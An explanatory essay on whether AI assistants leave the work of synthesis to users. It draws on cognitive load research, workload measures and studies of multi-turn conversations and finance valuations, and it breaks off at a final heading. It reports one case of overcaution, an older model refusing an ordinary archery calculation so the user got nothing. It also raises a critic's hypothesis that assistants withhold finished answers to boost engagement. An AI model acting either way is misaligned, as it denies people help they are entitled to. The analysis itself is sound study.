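# Do AI assistants leave the work of synthesis to their users?

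## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that answers requests in ordinary language. People use assistants to find information, compare options, draft text and plan work, handing over part of the thinking these tasks require. How much thinking this saves them depends on whether the answer is a finished result or material they still have to sort, combine, shorten and check. Psychologists, education researchers and specialists in human-computer interaction study this division of labour, mostly as cognitive offloading and cognitive load. They do not yet agree on how much work assistants leave to their users, why they leave it, or how it affects people's judgement and skills.

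Suppose a homeowner has to replace an old boiler. She explains that she has a 1970s house with an insulated loft and its original radiators, and that she expects to stay about ten years. She asks whether to install a heat pump, a gas boiler or a wood-pellet boiler. One assistant returns a long description of each, covering price, running costs, maintenance and suitability, and offers to say more about any of them. Another assistant recommends the heat pump. It says it is assuming that she stays ten years, that the insulation is sound and that electricity does not become much more expensive relative to gas. It adds that she should choose the gas boiler instead if the old radiators are too small to warm the rooms with the cooler water that a heat pump supplies.

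Even if every sentence in the three descriptions is correct, the homeowner still has to pick out the details that matter for her house, put the running costs on the same basis, notice where the descriptions rest on different assumptions, and reach a choice. The recommendation does that work for her, but she still has to have the radiators measured, decide whether the assumptions hold, and judge a comparison she did not make. The verification burden is the time and attention a person spends finding out whether AI output is correct and fit for use. She has some of this burden either way, but the descriptions at least show her the facts, while the recommendation may rest on a figure she never sees.

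### Offloading and synthesis

Risko and Gilbert (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading*, a review of psychological research, define their subject as physical action that makes a task less demanding by changing what information a person must process to do it. Examples include tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture and setting a reminder on a phone. Researchers have since extended the idea to AI assistants. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), for example, treats choosing how much help to request from an assistant as an offloading decision. The extension is fairly small because, as Armitage and Redshaw (2024) point out in *Can you help me?*, people outsourced their thinking to other people long before they had devices. In this wider sense, cognitive offloading means using something outside one's head, such as a note, a device or an AI assistant, to reduce the mental work of a task.

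How often someone uses an assistant reveals little about what they offload to it, since two people can each use one ten times, one to polish sentences and the other to produce the core of an argument. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) instead examines who carries out each operation, such as retrieval, comparison, calculation, summarisation or revision. In the heating case, the assistant retrieved the material and wrote three descriptions, leaving the homeowner to compare and condense them. Comparing and condensing are part of synthesis work, which is selecting, combining, reconciling and condensing material into a usable result.

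An answer without synthesis can still be a good one. If the homeowner had asked for an introduction to the three systems to help her think the matter through, three descriptions would have been a good answer. And no assistant could have recommended anything with confidence if she had said nothing about the house. So "synthesis left to the user" means only synthesis that the request called for and the assistant could have done, but that its answer omits. Deciding whether a case meets those two conditions takes judgement, so such cases are hard to count.

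*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarizes older research on offloading, which found that people do better on the task at hand but are later worse at remembering what they offloaded or doing it unaided. They also often decide to offload based on mistaken beliefs about their own abilities. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) describes three experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues, with 172 participants each. Offloading improved immediate performance but lowered scores on a memory test that participants did not expect. When participants knew about the test but had to offload anyway, the loss almost disappeared. This suggests that the loss comes from what people stop attending to rather than from the tool itself.

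Shaw and Nave draw a related distinction between offloading a task and surrendering the reasoning, which *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses to interpret its findings on students. Someone who uses a calculator for arithmetic offloads a bounded task but still works out how to solve the problem. Someone who adopts an AI answer with hardly any scrutiny gives up the reasoning too, which Shaw and Nave call cognitive surrender. A homeowner who reads the heat pump recommendation and has her radiators measured has offloaded a comparison. If she orders the heat pump based on the first line of the same recommendation, she has surrendered the decision.

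### Intrinsic and extraneous load

Cognitive load theory, which grew out of research on teaching, starts from the fact that working memory can hold only a little at a time. *Precision Proactivity* (Lepine, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a study of finance professionals working with an assistant, uses the theory to separate two sources of demand.

Intrinsic load is the mental demand that comes from the difficulty of the task itself. It rises with the number of elements a person must consider in relation to one another. In the heating choice, the running cost of a heat pump depends on the insulation and the radiators, and whether its purchase price pays off depends on the running cost and on how long the homeowner stays, so she has to consider them together. A heating engineer who has seen a hundred such houses recognises the combination as one familiar pattern and so has a lower intrinsic load.

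Extraneous load is avoidable demand that comes from how information is presented or organised. The three descriptions would add a lot of it if they gave running costs per year for one system, per unit of energy for another and as a percentage saving for the third, or if the warning about radiators appeared deep in a paragraph on maintenance. The homeowner would then spend effort converting figures and searching for the warning without understanding her options any better.

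Extraneous load is different from the synthesis an answer leaves to the user. A clear table of the three systems would impose little extraneous load but leave the homeowner to do the whole comparison. A recommendation can spare them that work and still impose extraneous load by rambling. An answer that omits the synthesis leaves the user with intrinsic load that the assistant could have removed, and disorganisation adds extraneous load to that. Evidence that disorganised answers hurt people's work is therefore only indirect evidence about the effects of missing synthesis.

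The theory also treats some load as useful. Lepine and colleagues explain that when the total load is manageable, people have capacity left to build knowledge that makes the next similar task easier. Removing extraneous load usually helps on complex tasks, but taking over the intrinsic part may remove practice as well as effort. That matters if the homeowner will need to make such a choice again.

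### How researchers measure mental effort

Mental effort has no unit, so researchers can only compare one condition with another. They can ask people how hard they worked (felt effort) or record something that changes as people work harder (measured effort). When they have only a record of a conversation, they look for signs of trouble in it.

The most common way to ask people about workload is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that NASA researchers developed for aviation in the 1980s. People rate a task on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. In the full version, they also see all 15 pairs of scales and pick the one in each pair that is closer to their own idea of workload. Each scale's weight is the number of times they pick it, and the overall score is the weighted average of the six ratings. Many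 researchers skip the weights. *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later* (Hart, 2006), a survey by the questionnaire's creator, covered 550 studies and found 29 that compared the two versions. Some favored the weighted version, some favored the unweighted one, and some found no difference.

The questionnaire is easy to administer, and it measures the experience itself. The separate scales can also help locate a problem, for instance by showing that frustration rose while time pressure did not. But ratings shift with whatever the person did just before, and Hart knows of no score that marks the point where workload becomes too high. Ratings also don't track performance reliably. A dull monitoring task, for example, can feel exhausting. Stojmenova and Sodnik (2018) note in *Detection-Response Task* that because people fill in the form afterwards, they may have forgotten the early part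 of a long task or give too much weight to its end. A high score from the homeowner would not show whether the decision was hard or the descriptions were badly written.

Reaction-time probes don't rely on memory. In the detection-response task, which comes from research on distracted driving, a person feels a small vibration, sees a light or hears a tone every three to five seconds and presses a button worn on the finger as fast as possible. The more the main task occupies the person, the more slowly they respond and the more signals they miss. Researchers compare response times with and without the activity they want to study. White, Rose and colleagues (2026) applied the method to programming with an AI assistant in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*.

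A probe of this kind measures load as it happens, whether or not the person is aware of it. It doesn't separate intrinsic from extraneous load, or useful effort from wasted effort, and White and colleagues caution that higher load is not always harmful. Slow presses can also be a sign of fading alertness, because response times reflect vigilance as well as workload, according to *Adopting Stimulus Detection Tasks for Cognitive Workload Assessment*. Responding to the probe is also an extra task. In driving trials by Stojmenova and Sodnik, it made drivers' speed less steady and their other tasks take longer.

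Neither method suits a working conversation that runs for hours. For such conversations, Lepine and colleagues compute indicators from the transcript. They break a job into subtasks, identify which subtasks each prompt and each answer touches, and score how well the two match. The worse the match, the higher the estimated extraneous load. They separately score three patterns that could all occur in the heating conversation. If the homeowner asks about running costs and the assistant starts on grant applications, that is task switching. If the assistant digresses into the history of refrigeration, that is information sprawl. If it skips her question about pellets and she has to ask again, that is truncation. They estimate intrinsic load from ratings of the subtasks on qualities such as how open the problem is and how much its parts depend on one another.

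This approach follows load turn by turn and separates the user's contribution from the assistant's, without interrupting anyone. Lepine and colleagues stress that it yields proxies, not measurements of anyone's mental state. Researchers must rebuild the list of subtasks for every new field. The scoring also treats a departure from the user's current subtask as more harmful than helpful, yet the unrequested warning about radiators might count as a switch even though it was the most useful sentence the homeowner could read.

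The simplest signs are prompts in which users repeat themselves or say that they are confused. Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026), in *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, searched for both in more than 84,000 conversations about money and health. They counted a prompt as a repetition if its wording scored at least 0.72 on a 0-to-1 scale of similarity to an earlier prompt in the same conversation, and used a trained classifier to find messages in which users had trouble understanding the answer. Conversations in which people asked for a comparison had 36% higher odds of a repeated prompt in finance and 44% higher odds in health than conversations without such a request. For simple look-ups, the odds were 19% lower in finance and 15% lower in health. The heating question is a comparison, the kind of request linked to more repeated prompts.

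The scale is impressive, and these people were pursuing their own purposes rather than an experimenter's. But nobody assigned them at random to tasks or assistants, so we can't tell from the figures what caused the trouble. People also rephrase requests that the assistant understood. A worse problem for the present question is that users who stop prompting appear satisfied, even if they are doing the synthesis themselves. A homeowner might copy three descriptions into a spreadsheet and spend the evening comparing them without sending another prompt.

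### Five claims and a tension

A critic could argue that companies want people to keep chatting, so their assistants hold back the finished answer, and users do the rest without noticing, until they grow careless and forget how to do the work. This argument combines five claims, some of which could be true while others are false, so each needs its own evidence.

- Assistants leave synthesis to users. To test this, someone has to compare requests with answers and judge both whether the request called for synthesis and whether the assistant could have supplied it.
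- Engagement is the cause. Engagement is how often, how long and how much people use a product, as its maker measures it. Unfinished answers do not prove this claim, because caution or ignorance of the user's circumstances could produce them too.
- Users do not notice the extra work. Here researchers need felt effort and measured effort from the same people on the same task.
- Oversight suffers. Oversight quality is how reliably a person accepts correct AI output and catches incorrect output, so the test requires tasks with errors that the experimenter knows about and the participant does not.
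- Skills change. The worry is deskilling, the loss of the ability to do a task unaided after a period of doing it with help. Only a test without the assistant can reveal it.

The claims about oversight and skills give reasons for an assistant to do more of the synthesis and reasons for it to do less. A user left to do the synthesis may run out of attention before reaching the step that contains an error, but a user given a finished synthesis may have no basis for judging it and get no practice at producing one. Xu, Xue and Tarafdar (2026), in *Cognitive Offloading in Human-GenAI Collaboration*, interviewed 45 working professionals and concluded that more offloading can lead people to accept output uncritically and do less to make up for its faults. Interviews can suggest such a mechanism but can't measure the size of its effect. Oertel and colleagues warn that in software, the time saved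 while an assistant generates code may be lost later, when a person needs to understand that code to correct it.

An answer that reduces effort today can still be the worse answer for someone who has to check it or do without it later. Wang and colleagues cite a study of note-taking by Chen and colleagues in which highly automated notes reduced effort at the time but also reduced later comprehension and retention, while intermediate forms of help could keep people more mentally involved. The heating recommendation is meant to work in a similar way. It makes the comparison for the homeowner but shows her the assumptions and gives her one decisive thing to check.

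## When an answer leaves the combining to the user

Three separate descriptions of heating systems clearly leave synthesis to the homeowner. A tutor's hint or a summary of a scientific dispute is harder to judge. It helps to split the definition into four conditions, because people who disagree about a case can then say which condition they disagree about. An answer leaves synthesis to the user when all of these are true:

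1. The request called for a combined result, such as a choice, a ranking, a plan or a short summary.
2. The assistant had the material, either in the conversation or within reach of a search.
3. Combining the material did not depend on values or facts that only the user holds.
4. The answer omitted the combination.

The three descriptions meet all four conditions. The homeowner asked which system to install, the assistant had the facts about each, she had described her house and plans, and the assistant didn't compare the systems.

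The third condition needs the most care, because some fact is nearly always missing. The assistant doesn't know how large the homeowner's radiators are, but it can still recommend the heat pump if they are large enough and the gas boiler if they aren't. A missing fact therefore justifies leaving out only the part of the synthesis that depends on it, and an answer can be right to omit that part but still omit synthesis the assistant could have done.

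### Hard cases

Suppose a user is choosing between a well-paid job abroad and a lower-paid one near an ageing parent, and gives an assistant the salaries and rents. The user has to decide how much money a weekly visit is worth, so the assistant can decline to choose without leaving anything out. But its answer is incomplete if it lists twenty considerations and never says that the choice is between an extra £9,000 a year and weekly visits. Working that out requires arithmetic and picking out the relevant considerations, and doesn't depend on the user's values.

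An assistant sometimes has to ask a clarifying question. If a parent asks how much of a medicine to give a child and doesn't mention the child's weight, for example, a guess could do harm. The case for asking is weaker when the user could give only two or three possible replies, because the assistant could answer for each of them.

Tutoring cases depend on the first condition. Suppose a student asks which cause of the First World War mattered most, and the assistant asks her to rank the causes herself. If she is using a program her school set up for practice, the request called for help with learning, and a finished ranking would have defeated the purpose. The same reply to a journalist on a deadline leaves the journalist with work the assistant was meant to do.

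An assistant can synthesise expert advice and still report that the experts disagree. Suppose two reputable guides give the homeowner opposite answers about heat pumps in 1970s houses. An assistant that only summarises each guide in turn leaves her to work out why they differ. It would do the synthesis for her by explaining that the guides agree about well-insulated houses and differ only because one assumes new radiators.

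Long conversations are the hardest cases to judge. Over thirty messages, the homeowner raises her budget, rules out pellets and mentions that she might move after five years. Then she asks what to buy. The assistant has all these facts, and its answer should respect them. If the reply doesn't say which of them it took into account, she has to scroll back and check. She never asked for a summary of what they had settled, so it's debatable whether the first condition holds, but without that summary she can hardly judge the recommendation.

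### OpenAI's sample answers

OpenAI has described something close to missing synthesis as a fault in its own product. *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), its March post announcing an update to ChatGPT's most-used model, says the earlier version could rely too heavily on web results and return long lists of links or loosely connected information. It says the new version is better at putting the most important information first. The post gives figures for factual errors but none for how often either version left the combining to users. It prints both versions' full answers to the same questions, and three of these pairs are suitable for the four-part test.

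One user asked for the biggest signing of the 2025–26 baseball offseason and why it matters for the sport's longer-term outlook. GPT-5.2 Instant named Juan Soto's contract with the New York Mets, which was from the previous offseason. GPT-5.3 Instant named Kyle Tucker's four-year, $240 million contract with the Los Angeles Dodgers. Both answers choose one player, give four reasons and draw a conclusion about where baseball's economics are heading, so neither leaves synthesis to the user. OpenAI presents the pair as an example of better synthesis, but the older answer's main fault is that it combined material about the wrong year. A reader who looked only for a clear conclusion would have accepted that answer. Both answers end by offering to explain something further, and the newer offer comes close to a teaser ending, which hints at useful information but withholds it until the user asks.

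Another user wanted help with trajectory calculations for very long-distance archery. The older version declined to help with hitting a real target and offered a menu of safer topics. The user went without a calculation because the model refused to do it, so this doesn't count as missing synthesis. The newer version asks for the bow's draw weight, the arrow's mass, the distance, the wind and the quantity to calculate. Only the archer knows these, so the gap is acceptable under the third condition. The answer also gives a rough estimate before the archer supplies anything. It works through an example at a typical arrow speed, which gives about 845 metres without air resistance, and puts the realistic maximum at 200 to 350 metres.

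The newer version does worst on the question of why the user can't find love in San Francisco. It gives nine numbered explanations, including endlessly comparing partners and people moving away, and concludes that the cause is usually some mix of the city's culture, timing, the people one meets and chance. The assistant then asks which of four problems the user has, such as not meeting anyone they like or relationships that start but don't deepen. Only the user can answer that, but the assistant could have merged the overlapping explanations and said which ones fit each problem. That part of the answer meets all four conditions. The older answer has the same gap but only six headings, so the update left this user more to sort through. OpenAI recommends the newer answer for its tone, because it drops an opening line that assured the user they were not broken.

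The company chose these single examples to show its product at its best, so we can't tell from them how often either version leaves synthesis undone. They do show that a model can improve in accuracy and tone without improving at synthesis.

### Length and difficulty

A finished synthesis can also be hard to read. Find User Insights, a service from Britain's Department for Education, answers questions with an AI summary of research and shows the source documents alongside. Research with users found that long summaries took effort to read, particularly in longer conversations and for neurodivergent people. One user complained of a "wall of text". Long blocks of document details under every summary added to the scrolling. The assistant had already combined the research, so the users' trouble was mostly extraneous load.

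The department's designers instructed the model to use plain English, short sentences and less repetition. They first tried the instructions in ChatGPT on existing summaries. In one example, the score on the Hemingway readability scale, where lower means easier, fell from 14 to 8. In the live service, the same instructions lowered one summary's score only from 14 to 11, and one of five test questions showed no improvement. The designers say the style instructions have less effect there because the live model also has to find the research and link its summary to the sources. The department says the redesigned page is easier to use, but its before-and-after figures measure only the wording.

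Besides the complaints about length, a subject expert objected that the summaries read as the whole truth when a lot was missing, and one user asked, "Can I use the research or not?" The department responded with a notice that the summaries are a starting point and people should check the original research before making decisions. Shortening a summary can make this problem worse, because the qualifications are often cut first.

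The study by Wang and colleagues gives a broader view of which answers cause trouble. It covers more than 84,000 conversations from July to October 2025, about 43,100 on finance and 41,500 on health. They come from people in the United States who agreed to share their ChatGPT or Gemini histories for payment, and over 95% took place in ChatGPT. The researchers split long chat histories into separate conversations wherever the topic appeared to change.

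Their two signs of trouble, repeated prompts and confusion about the answer, are both forms of repair, meaning a user's attempt to get a conversation back on track. The researchers did not count greetings, thanks and other short replies as repeats. They also did not count a question about an unfamiliar term as confusion about the answer, because the difficulty lay in the subject. They used classifiers to label what each user was trying to do and compared the odds of repair in conversations with and without each goal, adjusting for topic, assistant and answer style. An odds ratio of 2 means the odds of repair were twice as high in conversations with that goal, and a ratio of 1 means there was no difference.

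| User's goal | Repeated prompt, finance | Repeated prompt, health | Confusion about the answer, finance | Confusion about the answer, health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex research | 2.13 | 1.71 | 1.28 | 1.22* |
| Learning about a subject | 1.80 | 0.99* | 2.57 | 1.31 |
| Analysis of personal finances or health data | 1.56 | 1.61 | 1.66 | 2.01 |
| Comparing options | 1.36 | 1.44 | 1.81 | 0.90* |
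| Creating something | 1.60 | 1.68 | 1.65 | 1.06* |
| Simple look-up | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

*An asterisk marks a ratio that the data do not clearly separate from 1.*

In both fields, people repeated their prompts more often when they asked for research, analysis or comparison, which all require combining material. They did so less often for look-ups, which require almost no combining. One would expect this pattern if assistants often left the synthesis unfinished. Health comparisons fit especially well, because people repeated themselves more often but were no more likely to say that the answer confused them. They may have understood each part of the answer but still lacked the comparison they had asked for.

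Other explanations fit the table too. Learning about finance was associated with the most confusion, although a learner mainly needs a clear explanation of something unfamiliar. People who ask an assistant to create something, such as a letter, often resend a request with one detail changed because they are improving a draft. The researchers also did not adjust for the number of prompts in a conversation. A research project probably takes more prompts than a look-up, and each extra prompt is another chance to repeat a request.

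Repeated prompting is therefore only a proxy for synthesis left undone. It may count a homeowner as repeating herself when she asks for the same comparison over fifteen years instead of ten, and it misses one who asks again in entirely different words. More importantly, the researchers measured the length, vocabulary and formatting of answers but not whether an answer contained the conclusion the user asked for. To apply the four-part test, someone would have to read the requests and answers together.

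The study also doesn't support the rule that shorter answers are easier. Longer answers were associated with fewer repeated prompts in both fields. Each additional word was associated with about 0.3% lower odds of a repeated prompt, or roughly a quarter lower for every 100 words. Longer answers may be more likely to include what the user wanted. They may also be more likely to make the user give up, which would reduce repeated prompts too, so the finding doesn't support longer answers either.

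The effect of length also depended on the answer's vocabulary. Wang and colleagues measured lexical diversity, which is high when long stretches of text reuse few words. In short answers, a more varied vocabulary was associated with fewer repeated prompts. This association weakened as answers got longer in both health and finance. In finance, it disappeared at about 600 words and then slightly reversed. The researchers warn against treating 600 words as a general limit, because the number comes from a statistical model fitted to these conversations.

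Confusion about financial answers followed a similar pattern. It rose with length when answers were dense, with many nouns, verbs and adjectives relative to other words, and fell with length when they were less dense. Wang and colleagues suggest that readers have a "complexity budget" that lets them cope with density or length but not easily with both. They did not measure this capacity, so the budget is an interpretation of the results. It suggests that an instruction to be brief can backfire if it removes the explanation that makes a dense answer understandable.

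### Requests spread over several messages

Experimenters can study the problem in the homeowner's thirty-message conversation more directly by giving a model the same facts all at once or a few at a time. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) did this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* with 15 language models, the programs that underlie assistants, in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. They used 600 instructions for tasks such as programming, arithmetic, database queries and summarising about twenty documents. In one arithmetic problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. In the full version, the model receives all these facts at once, along with the question of how long he needs. In the split version, it first receives only the question of how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. A second model playing the user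 then reveals the other facts one message at a time.

Performance was 39% lower on average when the facts arrived in pieces across several messages. When the researchers listed the same pieces in one message, the models scored 95% as well as they did on the original wording, so the rewording explains little of the drop. The models could often still do the task, and most of the drop came from inconsistency. A model's score in its best runs fell by 16%, while the gap between its best and worst runs on the same instruction more than doubled.

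Laban and colleagues traced the failures to several behaviors. The models proposed full solutions too early, filled gaps with assumptions and then built on their own mistaken attempts. They also gave too much weight to the first and last messages and neglected those in between. Translation was an exception. Two models that received a German document two sentences at a time translated it about as well as when they had the whole text. The failures arise when a model has to combine information from different messages. In the translation task, each new pair of sentences only needed a translation added at the end, whereas a new fact about snowballs changes the entire answer.

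Most of these failures are wrong answers rather than missing ones, so the experiments don't measure how often assistants leave synthesis undone. They do show that users end up doing the work of recovery. Laban and colleagues advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to put all their requirements into a single message and start a new conversation with it. The user can ask the assistant to write that message, but still has to notice the failure, check that the list is complete and move it to the new conversation. The researchers call this advice cumbersome. By the four-part test, it returns synthesis to the user, because the final request called for an answer that met every requirement and the assistant already had all of them in the conversation.

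Newer models still have the problem, although estimates of its size vary widely. In February 2026, The Decoder reported in *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* that Laban's team had found the average drop had shrunk from 39% to 33%, with some models losing only 10 to 20% on programming tasks. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reran the six original tasks in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* and found that GPT-5.6 Luna lost about 14 points out of 100, compared with 19 for the older GPT-4o. Summarising, the task most like synthesis, was the most stable. But even the best summaries in the 2025 experiments scored only about 32 out of 100, so there was little room for a large drop in points.

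*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger losses. Eight models, several of them recent, averaged 92% when they received the task in one message and 55% when they received it in pieces. GPT-5.6 Luna lost about 30 points, twice as many as in the test by Li and colleagues. Part of the difference arises because Chen and colleagues left out the two writing tasks. The test's design may also contribute, since three different models fell to nearly the same score on database queries. GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 all dropped from above 94% to between 42% and 43%. On programming, GPT-5.6 Luna fell only from 96% to 93%, and Gemini 3.7 Flash stayed at 99%.

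Accuracy also depends on how the user's request changes during the conversation. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, tested GPT-5.5 on arithmetic problems. It scored 99% when it got all the details at once and 96% when the user added them over three messages. When the user also revised details and switched between tasks, the score fell to 80.5%. A homeowner may therefore lose little by adding facts over two or three messages, but she risks more if she also changes her mind and moves between questions.

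Chen and colleagues had a simulated user suggest changing a requirement and then reject the suggestion. The original task still stood, but accuracy fell by a further 8 points. In one problem, a worker earned $0.80 per task. The user proposed $0.90 and then withdrew the proposal, but GPT-5.6 Luna still used $0.90 in its calculation. The rejected suggestion appeared in about 60% of the new errors. For the homeowner, this would mean a recommendation that still took account of the pellet boiler she had ruled out twenty messages earlier.

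All of these conversations used simulated users, who reveal their facts in an orderly way and never give up. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a test built from real patients' questions, reports that GPT-5's average score fell from 75 out of 100 on the opening question to 59 by the second follow-up. This comparison is less controlled, because a patient's later questions may be harder than the first. Searching for documents doesn't remove the problem. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), every search method tested had a lower average score when the request came in pieces.

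Developers can reduce the loss through training. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes training a model to answer a request given in pieces as it would answer the complete one, and concludes that this kind of gap can largely be closed. Deleting the assistant's earlier replies is less dependable. When Li and colleagues replaced them all with "Acknowledged" on tasks with a right or wrong answer, about half of the failed conversations succeeded, but 15% of the successful ones failed.

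A simpler remedy is to restate what the user currently wants. Tack and colleagues added a complete and correct statement of the request to every message in a set of database tasks. In conversations where the user switched tasks, this raised GPT-5.5's accuracy from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% when the model received the whole request at once. The researchers knew exactly what the request was when they wrote those statements. An assistant writing its own could list a rejected proposal as settled, but the homeowner would be much more likely to notice "pellet boiler" in a one-line list of assumptions than to detect its influence on a page of recommendations.

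## What disorganised answers cost the user's work

Lepine and colleagues studied people who had work of their own to finish, unlike the simulated users in those experiments. In their study, 34 finance and accounting professionals valued a company with help from GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The parts of the valuation that people discussed in a disordered way tended to get lower grades. The study covers a realistic job in unusual detail, but it can't establish that the disorder caused the lower grades.

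The company was a fictional tyre manufacturer in merger talks, with invented accounts that ChatGPT could not have seen in training. The participants, freelancers earning $75 an hour, had at most ten hours for a job that normally takes a team days or weeks. They could use ChatGPT as much or as little as they liked. Their prompts averaged 34 words and its replies averaged 404, so they received about twelve words for every word they wrote.

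### From transcripts to scores

The researchers listed the subtasks by asking what each part of the valuation required and which parts had to come before others. In their example, planning a holiday splits into settling the place and time and then making the bookings. The final list had 101 subtasks for grading. Coders marked every transcript passage that touched on a subtask, more than 8,500 passages in total. Finance experts with a median of 18 years' experience then graded the participants' reports on each subtask.

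The list also works as a map, because related subtasks lie close together on it. An earlier version of the analysis used the map for a simple measure of how scattered a message is:

scatter = sum of the distances between all pairs of subtasks mentioned ÷ number of pairs

Suppose a reply mentions three subtasks. If two of them are 2 links apart and the third is 5 links from each, the score is (2 + 5 + 5) ÷ 3 = 4. A reply whose subtasks were closer together on the map would score lower.

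Subtasks alone don't capture the ideas in a message, so the researchers also built a knowledge graph, a network of finance concepts extracted from a collection of documents. Software turns each concept into a list of numbers called an embedding, and concepts with similar meanings get similar lists. "Discount rate" should therefore be close to "cost of capital" and far from "factory maintenance". These distances help show whether the concepts in a message belong with the subtask under discussion.

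Three scores for each participant and subtask go into the main analysis:

- **Extraneous load** starts from a running record of how the conversation has treated the subtask. The researchers score how well the prompts and replies fit that context, then reverse the sign so that a higher number means more disorder. The user's own muddled prompts raise the score too.
- **Intrinsic load** combines ratings of the subtask with signs from the conversation, such as how closely the subtasks mentioned together are related, or whether someone takes up a subtask without having recently dealt with those it depends on.
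- **Use of AI content** comes from matching sentences in ChatGPT's replies to sentences in the final report. It is higher when more of the report matches, and when the matches form continuous passages rather than fragments. It counts wrong material as well as right.

### The main result

The main model covers 1,178 participant-subtask combinations from 33 people. It excludes subtasks that a participant never discussed with ChatGPT or mentioned too rarely to score. It gives each participant a separate baseline grade to account for differences in valuation skill.

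Across three versions of this model, the coefficient for extraneous load was between -0.47 and -0.49. For intrinsic load it was about -0.15, and for use of AI content between +0.32 and +0.35. Lepine and colleagues standardised these three measures but left the grades on their original scale from 0 to 5. With a coefficient of -0.47, a subtask with one standard deviation more extraneous load has a predicted grade 0.47 points lower than a subtask that matches it on everything else in the model. For example, the predicted grade would be 2.25 instead of the average, 2.72. The standard deviation of the grades was 1.74, so this gap is a little over a quarter of a standard deviation.

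The coefficient for extraneous load is about three times the one for intrinsic load, which is consistent with avoidable disorder doing more harm than difficulty. But the researchers built the two scores from different components and may have measured intrinsic load less precisely. Random error in a score usually pulls its coefficient towards zero, which could explain part of the gap.

AI content was associated with better grades to about the same degree whether extraneous load was high or low. The estimated difference was small (+0.056), with an uncertainty range of roughly -0.09 to +0.20. There is therefore no sign in the data that disorder makes AI content less useful, though a modest effect remains possible.

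### How AI content offset part of the loss

People also used more AI content on the subtasks with more disorder. Lepine and colleagues used a mediation analysis to split the association between load and grades into a direct part and an indirect part. For the direct part, they compared subtasks with the same use of AI content and found that each additional standard deviation of extraneous load went with a grade 0.762 points lower. For the indirect part, they multiplied how much more AI content people used under higher load by how much grades rose with each unit of that content, which gave +0.222 points.

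The direct and indirect effects sum to -0.762 + 0.222 = -0.540, so greater use of AI content offset about 29% of the direct loss (0.222 ÷ 0.762). For intrinsic load, the direct effect was -0.164 and the indirect effect was +0.060, an offset of about 37%.

The direct figure is much larger than the -0.47 in the main model, and the two are not interchangeable. The related mediation model, which adds experience, has no separate baseline for each person, so differences between strong and weak participants can affect its results more than the main model's.

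The researchers suggest that people under strain offload more of the reasoning to ChatGPT. Another possible explanation is that a long reply gives people both more text to copy and more to keep track of. Length doesn't seem to explain everything, though, because replies with a sudden rise in extraneous load contributed more to the final reports even after the researchers adjusted for reply length.

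Experience changed both how much use of AI content rose with load and how much that use raised grades. For people one standard deviation above the average in years of experience, use rose steeply with load (0.896), but each unit of use raised the grade only slightly (0.192). For people one standard deviation below, use rose less (0.308) and each unit raised the grade more (0.618). Multiplying the two effects gives nearly the same indirect gain for both groups, 0.172 for the more experienced and 0.190 for the less experienced. The less experienced still lost far more overall (-0.719, against -0.252) because their direct loss was larger.

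A simpler comparison supports part of this pattern. The coefficient for extraneous load was -0.607 among the 20 less experienced participants and -0.220 among the 13 more experienced, the latter not statistically distinguishable from zero. But in the same comparison, AI content helped the experienced group slightly more (0.359 against 0.279), so the finding that novices gain more from AI content depends on the choice of model. Years of experience may also be a poor measure of skill in this sample, since participants with more experience got lower grades after controlling for seniority.

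### Which kinds of disorder mattered

Lepine and colleagues scored three patterns of disorder, and task switching by the assistant had the clearest link to poor work. An increase of one standard deviation in switching was associated with a grade about 0.22 points lower, after adjustment for the other two patterns.

Information sprawl looked harmful on its own, but most of its association with grades disappeared once the statistical model included switching. Extra material may therefore do little harm if it stays on the current subtask, and the researchers suggest it can even help. Truncation, in which the reply skips something the user asked about, did not reliably predict grades.

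Of the three, truncation is the closest to leaving synthesis to the user, but it misses the most important cases. If an analyst asks what a company is worth, and the reply gives one value based on cash flow and another based on assets, the reply would not count as truncated because it covers every subtask, even if the analyst still has to reconcile the two values. The study therefore provides evidence about disorder, but little evidence about the cost of missing synthesis.

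Users also got lower grades when they took up a subtask without having recently dealt with the ones it depended on. The same pattern in ChatGPT's replies had no comparable link to grades. Grades were higher when users brought closely related subtasks together in a prompt.

### How disorder carried over between messages

ChatGPT's replies had about half a standard deviation more extraneous load than the users' prompts, but this gap vanished once Lepine and colleagues accounted for the load in earlier messages. Users and ChatGPT each tended to stay near the load of their own previous message. One standard deviation more load in a prompt was associated with 0.27 standard deviations more in the user's next prompt, and the corresponding figure for ChatGPT's successive replies was 0.17.

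Disorder passed much less from one speaker to the other. A disordered prompt was followed by a slightly more disordered reply (0.089). The figure from a reply to the user's next prompt was 0.015, too small to distinguish from zero. The difference between the two figures could also be due to chance, so this is not firm evidence that disorder passes only from user to assistant.

The researchers conclude that ChatGPT does not tidy a sprawling prompt and that users do not reorganise the conversation after a sprawling reply. This counts against the simple idea that a messy answer muddles the user's next question. Messy answers could still do harm, since an analyst might spend twenty minutes sorting out a reply before writing a clear prompt, and so have less time for the report.

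### Could something else explain the lower grades?

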